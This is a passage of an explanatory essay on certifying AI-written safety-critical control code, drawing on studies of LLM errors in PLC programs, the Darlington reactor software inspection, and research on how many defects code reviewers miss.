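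In STPA, a newer method of hazard analysis, analysts start from the commands a controller can give and examine how each could lead to harm, for instance by coming too late or not at all. The command to close the valve might not come if the pressure stored in the program differs from the pressure in the pipe. According to the *STPA Handbook*, which promotes the method, comparisons with older methods showed that STPA found everything they found and many more scenarios, often ones that involved software or in which no part had broken. The older part-by-part approach is enough to find a broken wire, but STPA is likely to help more with the trapped gas, where every part works.

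### Errors in the code itself

In some defects, the code doesn't meet a clear requirement. A careful reader can, in principle, see these mistakes. Two studies from October 2026 measured how often AI makes them in PLC programs.

In *Compilation Is Not Correctness*, Chen, Hu and colleagues (2026) gave eight models 301 tasks whose written requirements had been checked by two PLC engineers. The researchers ran each AI-written program and a reference program on the same inputs, compared all the outputs after every scan, and counted any difference as a failure. With one draft per task, 85% of the programs compiled and 75% behaved correctly throughout. GPT-5.5 did best, at 84%, but stronger models have since come out.

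The models failed more often on tasks with longer reference programs. They succeeded on 87% of tasks whose reference program had at most 20 lines, but on only 49% of those with more than 80. The longest reference program had 170 lines, which is shorter than the gas station's program.

The researchers sorted 157 failures, from five of the models, by the main mistake. The right-hand column gives an equivalent for the gas station.

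| Main mistake | Share | How it might appear in the trip program |
|---|---|---|
| Updating an output wrongly | 27% | The alarm light goes out while the valve is still shut |
| Arithmetic or limits | 22% | A conversion error makes 4.5 bar read as 3.9 |
| Timing or order of steps | 16% | The program counts the votes before it reads the sensors |
| Reset or priority | 10% | Pressing reset reopens the valve while the pressure is high |
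| Keeping stored values | 9% | The program forgets a trip before anyone resets it |
| Detecting a change in a signal | 8% | A reset button that has jammed counts as a new press |
| Starting values | 6% | The program starts with a maintenance bypass switched on |
| Rounding | 2% | A reading just above the limit counts as equal to it |

Many of these mistakes show only briefly when the program runs. In one program for a motion-activated light, the AI's code called a timer before giving it the current sensor reading. The light came on one scan late and then behaved normally. A tester who looked only at the last scan of each test would have missed 98 of the 157 failures. To see that the two lines are in the wrong order, a reader has to follow the loop through several scans.

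In *PLCWorld*, Kim, Lee and colleagues (2026) connected AI-written programs to simulated machines that move parts and workpieces. Six models attempted 100 tasks. The task descriptions covered the equipment, the meaning of each sensor signal and the safety rules, and four practitioners had reviewed them, so gaps in the requirements are unlikely to explain most of the models' failures.

GPT-5.5 succeeded in 84% of runs on easy tasks, which had one basic function, but in only 25% on hard ones, where independent jobs shared equipment. On the hard tasks about positioning machinery, its programs broke a safety rule in 65% of the runs that started. Even among GPT-5.5's 889 successful runs, 16 broke a safety rule along the way.

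In a typical failure, the program tells a gripper to close, waits a fixed time and then starts the lift. If the gripper closes slowly but within its specified range, the lift rises without the workpiece. A reviewer can see the fixed wait but has to look up the gripper's slowest closing time to know that the wait is too short.

An overpressure trip resembles the easy tasks more than the hard ones, and Gemini 3.8 Flash succeeded in more than 95% of runs on the easy tasks. The models also had no chance to test or revise their programs, whereas an engineer at a gas company would let the AI do both. But Kim and colleagues found no consistent improvement when they tried four systems in which GPT-5.5 planned, checked and repaired its own programs. Chen and colleagues raised the share of correct programs from 75% to 83% by having each model write five drafts, repair the ones that didn't compile and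 use its own tests to choose one.

### Tests that repeat the mistake

One of those four systems, Agents4PLC, writes a program along with a list of properties the program should have, and a proof tool checks the program against the list. In one task, a gripper had to release a workpiece onto a receiver, and a sensor signal showed when the receiver had the piece. The AI treated the signal as showing that the receiver was ready, so it wrote a program that waited for the signal before letting go. The list of properties contained the same mistake, so the program passed the check. In the simulated plant, the gripper held on to the workpiece through all 1,600 scans, because the signal could only come after it let go.

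Of the eleven Agents4PLC programs that passed all their property checks, all but one worked under every condition that Kim and colleagues tried. However, the proof tool ran out of time on 69 of the 100 tasks.

Writing the tests separately removes only part of the problem. Chen and colleagues had each model write its tests before the code and in a separate session, so that it couldn't fit the tests to the code. For a sample of 24 tasks, they then ran the tests on the reference programs, which were correct by definition. The expected outputs were right for 84% of the scans, but 63 of the 138 usable sets of tests contained at least one wrong expected output. The researchers note that the tests and the code can still contain the same misunderstanding, because both come from the same model and the same requirements.

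If a test is wrong and the code is right, the test fails and somebody investigates. An error shared by the test and the code is more dangerous because the test passes, so nothing prompts an investigation. At the gas station, the code and all eight tests assume that every sensor works.

The tests were still useful. Using them to choose among five drafts, instead of taking the first one that compiled, replaced a faulty program with a correct one 49 times and a correct program with a faulty one 10 times. They also caught 73% of the small mistakes that the researchers planted in reference programs. A company should therefore let the AI write tests, but it shouldn't count them as an independent check. An independent check requires someone to work out the expected results from the hazard analysis, without relying on the AI's reading of the requirements.

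### Coding rules and the AUMOVIO pilot

Companies that build computers into machines often follow coding rules that forbid error-prone constructions. The best known are the MISRA rules for C and C++, which come from the car industry. Software can check most of them, so violations are easy to count.

In *Comparative Analysis of the Code Generated by Popular Large Language Models (LLMs)*, Umer (2025) asked five chatbots, none of them still current, for C++ code that fully complied with MISRA. Each answer contained between 13 and 67 violations. Some mattered little, such as the 12 of ChatGPT's 18 that came from a single line of test data.

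In *Generation and Verification*, published in October 2026, Zinovyeva, Taleb and colleagues describe a coding assistant they built for AUMOVIO, a German car-parts supplier. They first compared AI-written versions of 822 functions with the code AUMOVIO's engineers had written for real products, using coding rules inspired by the industry's standards. In C, the human code broke an average of 2.45 rules per function, and the AI versions broke between 1.22 and 1.80. The human code did better in C++, breaking an average of 0.84 rules per function, compared with between 1.25 and 2.88 for the AI versions.

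The AI's better score doesn't show that it writes safer C. The engineers often leave out a check because another part of the program has already made it, but the rule checker only matches patterns in the text, so it counts the missing check as a violation. The AI repeats the check everywhere, which improves its score but takes up memory and makes the program's timing harder to analyse. The researchers acknowledge this, and they didn't test whether any of the functions worked. The models they used, such as Claude Sonnet 4, date from mid-2025 or earlier.

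In the pilot, nine AUMOVIO developers volunteered to use the assistant for two weeks on their own production work. It could generate and edit code, and the developers could run its tool for checking code against the rules whenever they liked. The results come from a survey at the end. Nobody recorded how often the developers used each tool or whether any of the AI's code went into a product.

Four of the nine developers used the assistant daily and four rarely. The paper calls the checking tool the most used, but it received four votes and the others three each, a difference too small to mean much. The more telling finding is that developers also ran it on code they had written themselves. Five of the nine said the AI's code followed the rules most of the time, and one said it always did.

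Zinovyeva and colleagues also warn of "correlated blind spots", where the AI that writes the code and the AI that checks it miss the same defect, so they kept their rule checker separate from the model. At the gas station, even a separate rule checker would miss the broken wire, because no general coding rule mentions milliamps.

### Whether human authors make the same mistakes

Defenders of the reassurance can reply that people also forget broken wires and write tests based on their own misunderstandings. They are right about requirements. HSE collected its incidents long before AI could write code, and Boeing's engineers made their wrong assumptions without it. If the gas company replaced the AI with a human programmer, the requirements would still not cover a dead sensor.

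People and AI also find some of the same tasks hard. Knight and Leveson's students and the AI models that Ron and colleagues tested both made geometry errors in the missile-interceptor problem, though on different rules.

It is less clear whether AI-generated code contains more mistakes than human code. In *The Illusion of Safety* (Mahmud, Sikder and colleagues, 2026), the answer depended on the kind of tool used. The study compared C++ programs written by people with ones written by open-weight models, which anyone can download. Tools that examine code without running it found the two equally safe. When the researchers ran the programs, the AI-written ones were about twice as likely to have a confirmed violation, even after adjusting for length and the number of tests passed. A third kind of tool works through a program's possible runs mathematically, and it could not reach a result for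 every program. Where it did, it flagged the human-written programs more often.

Neither Chen's study nor the PLCWorld study had people attempt the PLC programming tasks it gave the models, so nobody knows whether an engineer's first drafts would score above or below GPT-5.5's 84% on Chen's tasks.

Humans and AI do seem to make somewhat different mistakes. AUMOVIO's engineers left out local checks but followed the company's conventions, while the AI tended to include the checks and break the conventions. *Contract Based Verification of Non-functional Requirements for Embedded Automotive C Code* (2026) reports a few early trials in which an AI-written car module and the original broke different MISRA rules. This matters to reviewers because their checklists come from experience with human mistakes. In *Questions and answers on AI and verification* (2026), Meyer writes that a tester of safety-critical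 systems asked at his talk whether testing needs a complete rethink, since so many successful techniques rely on knowing what bugs people create. It probably doesn't, because models learned from human code and reproduce many of its bugs, but a checklist based only on human mistakes will miss some of the AI's.

The largest difference may be how visible the unstated choices are. Thomas and Wagner classify uses of AI in safety engineering by the AI's autonomy, its impact, and the observability of its output. A human programmer who has also wired the cabinet knows that wires break, and may add the missing check without being asked. A reviewer can also ask the programmer why a line is there. A model will answer the same question, but unless somebody saved the original session, it has to reconstruct the reason from the code.

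A company can reverse this difference by having the AI write down its assumptions, which takes the AI very little effort and which human programmers seldom do. *AssumptionMiner* presents a tool that extracts a list of assumptions from AI-written code so that a developer can confirm or change each one. An engineer at the gas station who read "treats every sensor reading as valid" would be far more likely to think of a broken wire than one who read 300 lines of code without the check. But a model that wrote the code without accounting for a broken wire may also leave that assumption off the list.

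## How finished code can be reviewed thoroughly: the Darlington reactor

A reviewer can find a reason for every line of a program and still miss a case that no line covers. In 1989 and 1990, a Canadian electricity company and its regulator used a far more laborious review on the software that shuts down the reactors at Darlington, a nuclear power station east of Toronto. People wrote that software, but the regulator was in much the same position as someone certifying AI-generated code. It had a finished and tested program, requirements too vague to check it against, and doubts about how the developers had worked.

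### Finished code that the regulator could not check

Each Darlington reactor has two independent shutdown systems. One drops neutron-absorbing rods into the core, and the other injects a neutron-absorbing liquid. Like the gas station's trip, each system has three sets of sensors and acts when two of the three signal a trip. They were the first safety systems in a Canadian nuclear plant to rely on software for the trip decision. The rod system's program was written in FORTRAN and the liquid system's in Pascal, and they ran on different makes of computer. Each system had to be available at least 99.9% of the time.

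For *An International Survey of Industrial Applications of Formal Methods*, Craigen, Gerhart and Ralston (1993) interviewed people on all sides of the dispute over Darlington's software. The Atomic Energy Control Board, then Canada's nuclear regulator, had no objection in principle when the utility, Ontario Hydro, proposed using computers in 1982. In 1985, the board's auditors found that the developers were not always following their own plan, and its staff objected that coding had begun before the specification was issued. By 1987, the staff could not tell from the documents whether the software met its requirements, and hired David Parnas, a computer scientist at Queen's University in Ontario.

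Parnas advised the developers to restructure the software so that people could review it. Ontario Hydro refused, arguing that the code had a good history, that nobody had found a safety problem in it, and that a rewrite could introduce new mistakes. Nuclear software experts in the US, the UK, France and Germany told the regulator that there might be a serious problem. Late in 1988, Ontario Hydro's own review concluded that the software did not meet its original design standards. In January 1989, with the station nearly ready to run, Parnas proposed a way to inspect the code mostly as it was.

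### Parnas's procedure

*Software Certification Experience in the Canadian Nuclear Industry* (Wassyng, Lawford and Maibaum, 2011) describes the four steps of the inspection. Wassyng worked on the inspection as a contractor.

1. **Required behaviour.** AECL, the state company that had developed the shutdown systems, and Ontario Hydro described mathematically what each system should do. They used the existing requirements and design documents and the knowledge of people who understood these reactors. Wassyng and Lawford, in *Lessons Learned from a Successful Implementation of Formal Methods*, add that the plan was to do this without reference to the code. Had the writers filled gaps by looking at the program, they would have copied its mistakes into the document meant to expose them.

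2. **Actual behaviour.** A team of analysts took each subprogram and worked out a table of what it does. The table gives every output in terms of the inputs and any values stored from earlier scans. The intermediate variables that a programmer invents along the way disappear.

3. **Comparison.** A separate team, which had not made the code tables, compared them with the required behaviour. Where the two differed mathematically, the team worked out whether the program would behave differently. Ontario Hydro's safety division then had to resolve the differences, and the developers changed the code only where there was a safety concern.

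4. **Walkthrough.** The utility and AECL presented the results to the regulator, with an independent consultant to the regulator as moderator. Richard Taylor, who checked the work for the regulator, ended up writing many of the proofs himself and asked questions wherever his results differed from the utility's.

Kurt Asmis, who ran the regulator's division for approving such software, calls the usual line-by-line reading "error prone" in *Inspection of Safety Critical Software*. Tables help because they show the outcome of a whole section of code at once. They also let reviewers work up from small sections to larger ones. In *Software Inspections We Can Trust*, Parnas (2002) explains that once someone has summarised a section precisely, colleagues can use the summary to inspect the surrounding sections without rereading the code it describes.

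The procedure also makes it harder for reviewers to be lazy. Parnas (2005) points out in *Document Driven Testing and Inspection* that in ordinary reviews it is easier to say "OK" than to hunt for subtle errors, and nobody reviews the approval. Analysts at Darlington had to submit tables that someone else could check for mistakes.

### The pressure vote as a table

Suppose the gas station's requirements say that the valve must shut when two of the three sensors read above 4 bar, and stay shut until somebody presses reset after the pressure has fallen. The AI writes:

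```
votes := 0;
IF P1 > 4.0 THEN votes := votes + 1; END_IF;
IF P2 > 4.0 THEN votes := votes + 1; END_IF;
IF P3 > 4.0 THEN votes := votes + 1; END_IF;

IF votes = 2 THEN
    ValveShut := TRUE;
ELSIF Reset AND votes < 2 THEN
    ValveShut := FALSE;
END_IF;
```

A reader going line by line might paraphrase the second half as "if two sensors are high, shut the valve; if somebody presses reset and fewer than two are high, open it", which matches the requirements almost word for word. The program can also pass a test of all eight combinations of high and normal readings if the tester works up from no high sensors to three without pressing reset, because the valve is already shut when the last combination comes.

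Now one engineer writes a table of what the valve should do, a second derives a table from the code, and a third puts them side by side:

| Sensors above 4 bar | Reset button | Required | What the code does |
|---|---|---|---|
| None or one | Not pressed | No change | No change |
| None or one | Pressed | Open | Open |
| Two | Either | Shut | Shut |
| Three | Either | Shut | No change |

The last row shows that the code tests for exactly two votes when it should test for two or more. If the pressure rises slowly, the sensor readings pass 4 bar one after another, the count goes through two, and the shutoff valve closes. If the regulating valve fails suddenly and all three readings pass the limit between two scans, the count jumps to three and the shutoff valve stays open for as long as all three stay high.

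The second engineer might have misread the code in the same way as the line-by-line reader. Two rules that Wassyng and Lawford give for such tables guard against this. If the conditions in the rows are c₁ to cₙ, then

cᵢ ∧ cⱼ is false whenever i ≠ j, and c₁ ∨ c₂ ∨ … ∨ cₙ is true.

No two rows may apply at once, and some row must always apply. A table with rows only for zero, one or two sensors reading high breaks the second rule, so the engineer has to go back to the code and check what it does when three read high.

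"No change" is useful too, because it leads someone to ask what the valve was doing before, and so to look up its starting value after a power cut.

The table would not catch the broken wires, though. A dead sensor counts as not above 4 bar, and the required and actual columns match in that case. The rule that some row must apply covers only the inputs that the table's writers chose. If they had used the current in milliamps as the input, they would have had to specify what happens below 4 milliamps, and they would have noticed the missing requirement. Something similar happened in the later Darlington documents. One table covers a pair of on and off buttons, including the case where an operator presses both, and a more detailed version also specifies what to do when a button is stuck.

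### What the inspection found

Participants still disagreed about this years later. Parnas reports that inspectors of a nuclear plant's software, evidently Darlington's, found 218 discrepancies after six years of careful testing, and says that some errors at Darlington were serious. He told Craigen and colleagues that one major error came from an ambiguity in the documents and had escaped all earlier tests and reviews. Ontario Hydro and AECL maintained that nobody had found a safety-related problem. Dominic Chan of AECL, who led the work on the required behaviour of the rod system, thought writing the requirements precisely was worthwhile but the proofs added little except to convince the regulator.

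Most of these statements are compatible, because many discrepancies do not affect safety. For example, a program can log an event differently from its specification and still shut down the reactor. The utility's flat denial is harder to accept, because Craigen and colleagues concluded that an earlier version contained safety-related discrepancies and that the developers changed the code in a few such cases. The regulator helped fund their survey, but the researchers also interviewed the utility and AECL, and participants reviewed the drafts.

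The inspection's harshest critic is Bill Kelly, who worked on it for Ontario Hydro. In a talk called *Parnas Tables*, Kelly says that it produced "no increase in safety" and ignored real issues such as timing, the compiler and the kernel, the small core program that schedules the rest. This criticism is partly fair, because the inspectors relied on testing to check the compilers, and Wassyng and Lawford concede that their methods have always handled logic better than timing. But Kelly's claim about safety conflicts with the code changes that Craigen and colleagues report.

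Ontario Hydro also hired Nancy Leveson, the investigator of the Therac-25 accidents, who thought the code could be reviewed as it was. A fault tree analysis starts from a dangerous failure and works backwards to see whether the code could cause it. The analysis of the Darlington code found no error that could lead to a hazard, but it still prompted 42 changes. Because this method starts from the failure, it complements the tables, which can only be as good as the stated requirements.

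### What it cost

Most accounts say the two programs had 7,000 lines of FORTRAN, 13,000 of Pascal and 6,000 of assembler, a language close to the machine's own instructions. Those figures make the job look larger than it was. When Craigen and colleagues asked for a proper count, they learned that the rod system had only 2,547 executable lines, with about 19,600 lines of comments. The figures also make the job look easier than it was. For each shutdown system, the specifications, code and proofs filled 25 three-inch binders, and Kelly shows a subroutine with 34 executable lines that would need about 21 pages of tables.

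The inspection took an estimated 35 person-years. At its peak, 25 to 30 people were working on it by hand, using Microsoft Excel to draw the tables. Completion was always said to be "two weeks away", and Wassyng, who had signed on for six weeks, stayed nearly ten months.

Estimates of the cost vary widely. Craigen and colleagues estimate that the shutdown computers cost about C$16 million including hardware, and that a quarter of this, C$4 million, went on verification. Kelly gives more than $18 million in one place and more than $30 million in another. The $18 million seems to be a rough calculation for 60 people working 60 hours a week for a year at $100 an hour, which is far more labour than the reported 35 person-years. The C$4 million fits that effort much better, at about C$114,000 per person-year.

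The delay cost more than the C$4 million spent on the work, and both exceeded the C$1 million that Ontario Hydro had originally expected to save by using computers. Problems with the shutdown software held up the licence by at least two or three months and perhaps by as much as a year. Each month cost the utility C$20 million in interest, so even a two-month delay would have cost C$40 million. Parnas points out that vibration and faulty bearings were also delaying the station, so the software may not have caused the whole delay.

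### A licence on condition of a redesign

The regulator allowed the first reactor to run at 1% power in November 1989, after the rod system was inspected, and at full power in February 1990, after the liquid system was inspected. In its letter of 23 February, the regulator called the software "acceptable for the present" but "unsuitable in the longer term". According to Wassyng and colleagues, the licence was provisional, ran for a specified number of years and allowed no changes to the shutdown systems. Ontario Hydro had to redesign the software so that people could maintain it. Before starting, it had to propose a programme for defining a suitable standard.

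The regulator accepted that the program was safe to run. But it objected that if anybody changed the code, it would be hard to judge whether the new version was safe without repeating the entire inspection.

This is close to the common reassurance that qualified people will review the final code and then lock it. Parnas thought the software was probably among the most exhaustively analysed ever written. Even so, the regulator accepted it only as a temporary measure, because plants change. If the gas company replaces its sensors with ones that cover 0 to 10 bar, the formula that converts current into pressure must also change, and an approval based only on a review of the old code provides little evidence that the new code is safe.

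### The redesign

Ontario Hydro and AECL spent much of the 1990s on the new software. They wrote the requirements as tables from the start and checked the work in two smaller steps, first the design against the requirements and then the code against the design. Wassyng and Lawford write that the second step was "remarkably straightforward" once programmers had written most of the code from tables.

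To make the software maintainable, the developers used information hiding, a principle Parnas had proposed in the 1970s. They listed likely future changes and confined each one to a single module, a self-contained part of the program. They also verified the software for a range of values for many constants. At the gas station, engineers could prove the program correct for any trip limit from 3.5 to 4.5 bar, and then lower the limit from 4 to 3.8 without a new proof.

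Software now did part of the checking. Lawford and Wassyng (2012), in *Formal Verification of Nuclear Systems*, report that a theorem prover, a program that checks mathematical proofs, verified about 70% of more than 200 blocks of the design. After any change to the documents, the developers could rerun these proofs overnight. They also had to do all of this work by hand, because an undetected error in the tool could have hidden an error in the design.

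The regulator needed to do much less this time. It had followed the new process as Ontario Hydro developed it and agreed with it in principle, so it reviewed in detail only a sample of the finished work, chosen so that the developers could not predict it. In 1989, it had lost confidence in how the developers worked, so the inspectors had to go through the whole program. Evidence about how people made the code therefore affected how much the regulator had to review, even though it could read the code both times.

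Wassyng and colleagues conclude that checking software after the fact is much harder than it needs to be, and that quality has to be built in from the start. They helped build the new process and naturally favour it. They also give no total cost for the redesign, so readers can't work out how much it saved. But their reason is convincing. In 1989, the teams had to trace the code almost all the way back to the requirements in one step, and nobody had written the program with such a check in mind.

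### Applying the procedure to AI-written code

The table method works on any code, whoever wrote it, because the analysts derive the tables from the program text. Asmis also gives a reason to use it on AI drafts in particular. The regulator inspected the Darlington code closely because programmers had written it by hand from informal requirements in ordinary language. It accepted testing as enough for the compilers because they had proved reliable in service. A language model also works from ordinary language, and it has no comparable record of reliability.

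The gas station's program would take less work to review because it is small. Even if all 35 person-years had gone into the rod system's 2,547 executable lines, reviewing 300 lines at the same rate would take about four person-years. The real figure should be well below that, because the effort also covered the liquid system and the people involved were inventing the method as they went. A company could easily justify the expense for one program that runs at 1,000 stations, but not if the AI wrote a slightly different program for each station.

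An AI could draft the tables of what the code does, which would cut the labour further. People who know the plant should write the table of required behaviour before they look at the AI's draft. If the model wrote that table too, it could repeat its own misreading there as easily as in its tests.

The speed of change is a bigger difficulty. Rick Hohendorf, who led the work on the code tables at Darlington, described the software as a moving target because the team began with its second version and had to update the tables for the third. An AI can produce a new version in minutes, and if it rewrites the whole program to alter one alarm, every table derived from the old code is out of date. The remedy from the redesign, keeping each likely change in its own module, still applies if the AI edits only that module.

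An AI draft also lacks an author who can explain why a line is there. The comparison makes up for some of this by revealing choices that the draft doesn't explain. If the AI has added a two-second delay before the valve shuts, the delay appears in the table for the code but not in the table of requirements. At Darlington, the inspectors could raise such differences with the programmers. For instance, Parnas objected to self-checking code that seemed to serve no purpose, and AECL eventually agreed to remove it. At the gas station, an engineer has to use what is known about the pipes to decide whether the delay should stay.

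Human authors can't always explain their code either. By the time of the redesign, the team no longer knew the reasons for some decisions made 15 to 20 years earlier, and in at least one case this led them to include a requirement that later caused problems. The developers therefore recorded a reason for each function wherever they could. If the gas company keeps the two-second delay, its engineer should write down how fast the pressure can rise and how much the pipes can withstand, because the next reviewer will have nobody to ask.

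## How many defects reviewers find, and why the code's origin still counts

Inspecting Darlington's shutdown software took 35 person-years, but an ordinary review takes hours or days. A certifier who is told that such a review found no problems needs to know how many problems these reviews tend to miss.

### From inspections to pull requests

Code review became a formal discipline in 1976, when Michael Fagan of IBM published a procedure with planning, individual preparation, an inspection, rework and a follow-up. Monperrus (2026), in *The End of Code Review*, estimates that it takes up to 3% of a project's total effort.

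Most companies now use a lighter form of review. A programmer submits a change, called a pull request, and a colleague reads it and comments before it joins the main program. Monperrus cites two studies of how this worked at Microsoft. In 2013, Bacchelli and Bird found that developers reviewed code mainly to find defects, but that most of their comments were about style, small improvements and the author's intentions. Two years later, Czerwonka, Greiler and Tilford argued in *Code Reviews Do Not Find Bugs* that reviews do not find deep mistakes in logic and are mainly useful for spreading knowledge and keeping code easy to maintain.

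A count of comments can't show how many defects the reviewers overlooked. For that, an experimenter needs code with known defects.

### Experiments with known defects

In *Programmers Are Poor and Overconfident Judges of LLM-Generated Assertions*, Kaufman and Murali (2026) tested 86 Python programmers, two-thirds of them professionals. An assertion is a line of code that states what must be true of a program's result, for example that the valve is shut whenever two sensors read above 4 bar. Each programmer judged ten assertions, each shown next to the short function it was meant to describe. Half of the assertions were wrong, containing real mistakes made by GPT-3.5 and GPT-4.

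The programmers recognised 74% of the correct assertions but only 49% of the wrong ones. As a result, about 41% of the assertions they accepted were wrong, compared with 50% of the original set. One function listed the numbers that two lists have in common. Only 10% of the programmers noticed that its assertion would reject a correct answer if a shared number appeared twice in the first list.

The programmers' confidence averaged about 4 out of 5 whether they were right or wrong. Kaufman and Murali also found no sign that experienced programmers did better. Adding a plain English explanation didn't help overall, and an explanation that left out part of what the assertion checked made people more confident than no explanation did.

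In an older experiment, reported in *Deep Learning-based Code Reviews* (2024), developers reviewed small programs, such as a stopwatch and a to-do list, that contained planted problems. Those who reviewed the code without help found a median of 50% of the problems. Some, such as duplicated code, made the program harder to maintain without making it wrong.

Neither experiment used safety-critical code. An engineer who has two days, a hazard analysis and a professional reputation at stake should do better than someone who spends two minutes on each question of an online survey. But the assertions were short and the programmers knew that some might be wrong, whereas the gas station's reviewer has 300 lines to read and may expect to find nothing. The two experiments suggest that a quick review can realistically find about half of the defects. A company that claims a much higher rate for its own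 reviewers should have measured it.

### Automation bias

People tend to check less carefully when an automated system has already given them an answer. Psychologists call this automation bias, and *Trusting the Tool* (2026) describes the two kinds of error it produces: errors of commission, in which people follow wrong advice, and errors of omission, in which they overlook a problem because the system didn't mention it. In *Why reviewing AI-generated code is devilishly hard*, Spinellis gives a duplicated routine as an example of commission in code and a missing error handler as an example of omission.

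At the gas station, a reviewer would make the first error by accepting an AI's comment that the line removing negative pressures "filters out sensor noise", and the second by forgetting about broken wires because the AI's list of concerns didn't include them.

*Deep Learning-based Code Reviews* gives some evidence that reviewers overlook problems an AI review omits. One group of developers started from a review by GPT-4, which on average had found 42% of the planted problems. Their final reviews found a median of 50%, the same as those of developers without help. They kept most of GPT-4's comments and added few planted problems of their own. Across 24 reviews, they commented on 371 different lines, while the developers without help commented on 484. In other reviews, the researchers wrote a complete list of the planted problems and presented it as the AI's work, and the developers usually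 reported all of them. The quality of the final review therefore depended heavily on the quality of the list the developers started from.

The simplest remedy is to have people reach their own verdict before they see the AI's. *Trusting the Tool* reports that this reduces over-reliance in other kinds of AI-assisted decisions.

Labelling code as AI-generated seems to help reviewers less than one might hope. Khojah, de Oliveira Neto and colleagues (2026), in *Same Scrutiny, More Time*, tracked the eyes of 32 software practitioners as they reviewed four Python files. People had written all the code, but the researchers labelled parts of it as AI-generated. Participants looked at the labelled parts for longer, by up to 60% where the code was complex. But their eyes moved in jumps of about the same length, which the researchers take as a sign that they read no more thoroughly. The researchers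 planted faults to make the task realistic but didn't score who found them, so the experiment can't show whether the extra time was useful.

Some people distrust AI code too much. *Human Reviewers' Attitudes Toward LLM-generated Security Patches* (2026) describes an experiment in which 111 students and 14 professionals chose between repairs for security flaws. When participants learned that an AI had written the repair they had picked, they tended to switch to the human-written one, regardless of technical merit. At a gas company, one engineer could approve a neat AI draft too easily while another replaces good AI code with worse code of their own.

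### Reading speed

In Kaufman and Murali's experiment, programmers who caught a wrong assertion spent an average of 123 seconds on it, while those who missed it spent 97. When the assertion was correct, programmers who judged it correctly took about as long as those who didn't. At 123 seconds per line, the gas station's reviewer would need just over ten hours to check 300 lines, plus time to consider how the lines affect one another.

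People who already suspect a problem may take longer because they stop to confirm it, so slowing down by 26 seconds won't necessarily lead a reviewer to the mistake. Kaufman and Murali also asked ten developers to think aloud. In 18 of the 29 cases where a developer judged an assertion to be wrong, they worked through an example that would break it, usually to confirm a suspicion. When developers relied on intuition, they were wrong in 7 of 12 cases. A manager should therefore ask reviewers which inputs they tried, because hours spent reading are easy to record but are weak evidence of what a reviewer did.

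Reviewers are also less effective when a change is large. Yang, He and colleagues (2026), in *(When) Should a Software Factory be Lights-off?*, cite earlier research showing this for people, and found the same for AI reviewers. The gas company can help its reviewer by splitting the program into parts to check one at a time.

### The November 2026 survey

Many developers doubt they can keep up with reviewing AI-generated code. For *From Delegation to Action Approval* (November 2026), Wu, Wermke and colleagues surveyed 203 people in August and September who use AI coding agents, which are models that can edit files and run commands on their own. Of the 202 who responded to the statement, 140 (69%) agreed that line-by-line review cannot keep up with agent-written code. Some 55% found it hard to review large changes, and 51% found it hard to spot problems in code that looked plausible. About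 half said they carefully reviewed most or all of the code their agents wrote.

The respondents were volunteers paid six dollars each, so the percentages may not hold for developers in general. The percentages also measure opinions, not missed defects. But about a third of the respondents worked on safety-critical systems, and they let an agent take actions, such as running commands, without looking closely first more often than the others did. The gas station's code is only 300 lines long, so the complaint about the difficulty with plausible-looking code is more relevant there.

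Other evidence suggests that people are still reviewing. In *3100 Opinions on Code Review in an AI World*, Agarwal, Miller and colleagues (2026) studied public projects on GitHub, a website where programmers share code. In mid-2025, more than half of the agent-written changes that projects accepted had no human review. By early 2026, the share had fallen towards 14%, about the same as for human-written changes. However, for 40% of agent-written changes, the only reviewer was the developer who had run the agent, while 21.5% of human-written changes lacked an independent reader. Changes without an independent reader wouldn't satisfy IEC 61511, which requires a reviewer who took no part in the development.

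In *Quo Vadis, Code Review?*, Dorner, Thode and colleagues (2026) surveyed 100 developers at five companies. The developers spent a median of about three hours a week on review. 47% expected this time to increase over the next five years, and 23% expected it to fall.

### What a clean review is worth

Suppose a review catches a critical defect 80% of the time, a higher rate than either experiment found, and the reviewer of the gas station's program finds nothing. How likely is it that a critical defect remains?

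The chance that a program has a critical defect after passing review depends on where the program came from. If a source leaves a critical defect in half of its programs, 500 out of 1,000 will have one. Suppose the review catches 400 of these and passes the other 100, along with the 500 sound programs. Then 100 of the 600 programs that pass, or 16.7%, have a critical defect.

If 1,000 programs come from a better source, which leaves a critical defect in only 5% of them, the review catches 40 of the 50 defective programs and passes the other 10, along with the 950 sound ones. Of the 960 programs that pass, 10 have a critical defect, or about 1.0%.

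In general, if p is the chance that the source left a critical defect and d is the chance that the review catches it, then

chance that a defect remains = p(1 − d) / [p(1 − d) + (1 − p)].

The formula assumes that the reviewer raises no false alarms on sound programs.

| Chance that the review catches the defect | Defect remains, if the source leaves one 50% of the time | Defect remains, if the source leaves one 5% of the time |
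|---|---|---|
| 50% | 33.3% | 2.6% |
| 80% | 16.7% | 1.0% |
| 95% | 4.8% | 0.3% |
| 99% | 1.0% | 0.05% |
| 100% | 0% | 0% |

Programs from the two sources carry the same risk after review only if reviewers find every defect. As the detection rate approaches 100%, both risks shrink towards zero and the difference between them matters less in practice. At lower rates, a certifier who disregards a program's origin ignores useful evidence. A company would have to raise its detection rate from 80% to about 99% to make a program from the worse source as trustworthy as one from the better source.

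The gas station's target is a pfd of 0.005. If the defect stopped the trip from working in every emergency, a 16.7% chance of having it would be 33 times the target, and even a 1.0% chance would be twice the target. A simple test would expose a program that never trips, so a defect that survives to this stage is more likely to stop the trip only in some emergencies. If it did so in one emergency out of 50, a 16.7% chance of having it would add 0.0033 to the pfd, about two-thirds of the target, and a 1.0% chance would add 0.0002.

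All these inputs are illustrative, and the worse source could be either AI or human. The models that Chen and colleagues tested got about half of the longer PLC tasks wrong, but many of those errors would not be critical, and no comparable figure exists for engineers.

Studies comparing AI and human code outside industrial control have conflicting results. Kraishan (2026), in *Not All Agents Are Equal*, compared 37,623 changes by five coding agents with a matched set by people. The odds that a change contained a suspicious security pattern, such as a password written into the code, were 37% lower for the agents. Cotroneo, Improta and Liguori (2025), in *Human-Written vs. AI-Generated Code*, examined more than 500,000 samples and found more high-risk vulnerabilities in the AI's code, though the models are now old. At the company studied in *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (2026),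 developers fixed bugs slightly more often after submitting AI-written changes, but they also added features more often, so the extra fixes may only mean they were busier.

A certifier should therefore look at specific facts about the code's origin rather than assign one defect rate to "AI" and another to "human". Useful facts include which model wrote the code, how that model performed on similar tasks, whether anyone did a hazard analysis first, and how many defects earlier programs from the same process turned out to contain.

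Origin can also affect the detection rate. If an AI's mistakes look more plausible than a person's, the same reviewer will catch fewer of them. Suppose an AI and an engineer each leave a critical defect in 5% of their programs, but the reviewer catches 80% of the engineer's defects and only 50% of the AI's. After a clean review, the chance that a defect remains is 1.0% for the engineer's program and 2.6% for the AI's.

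### Planting defects to measure a review

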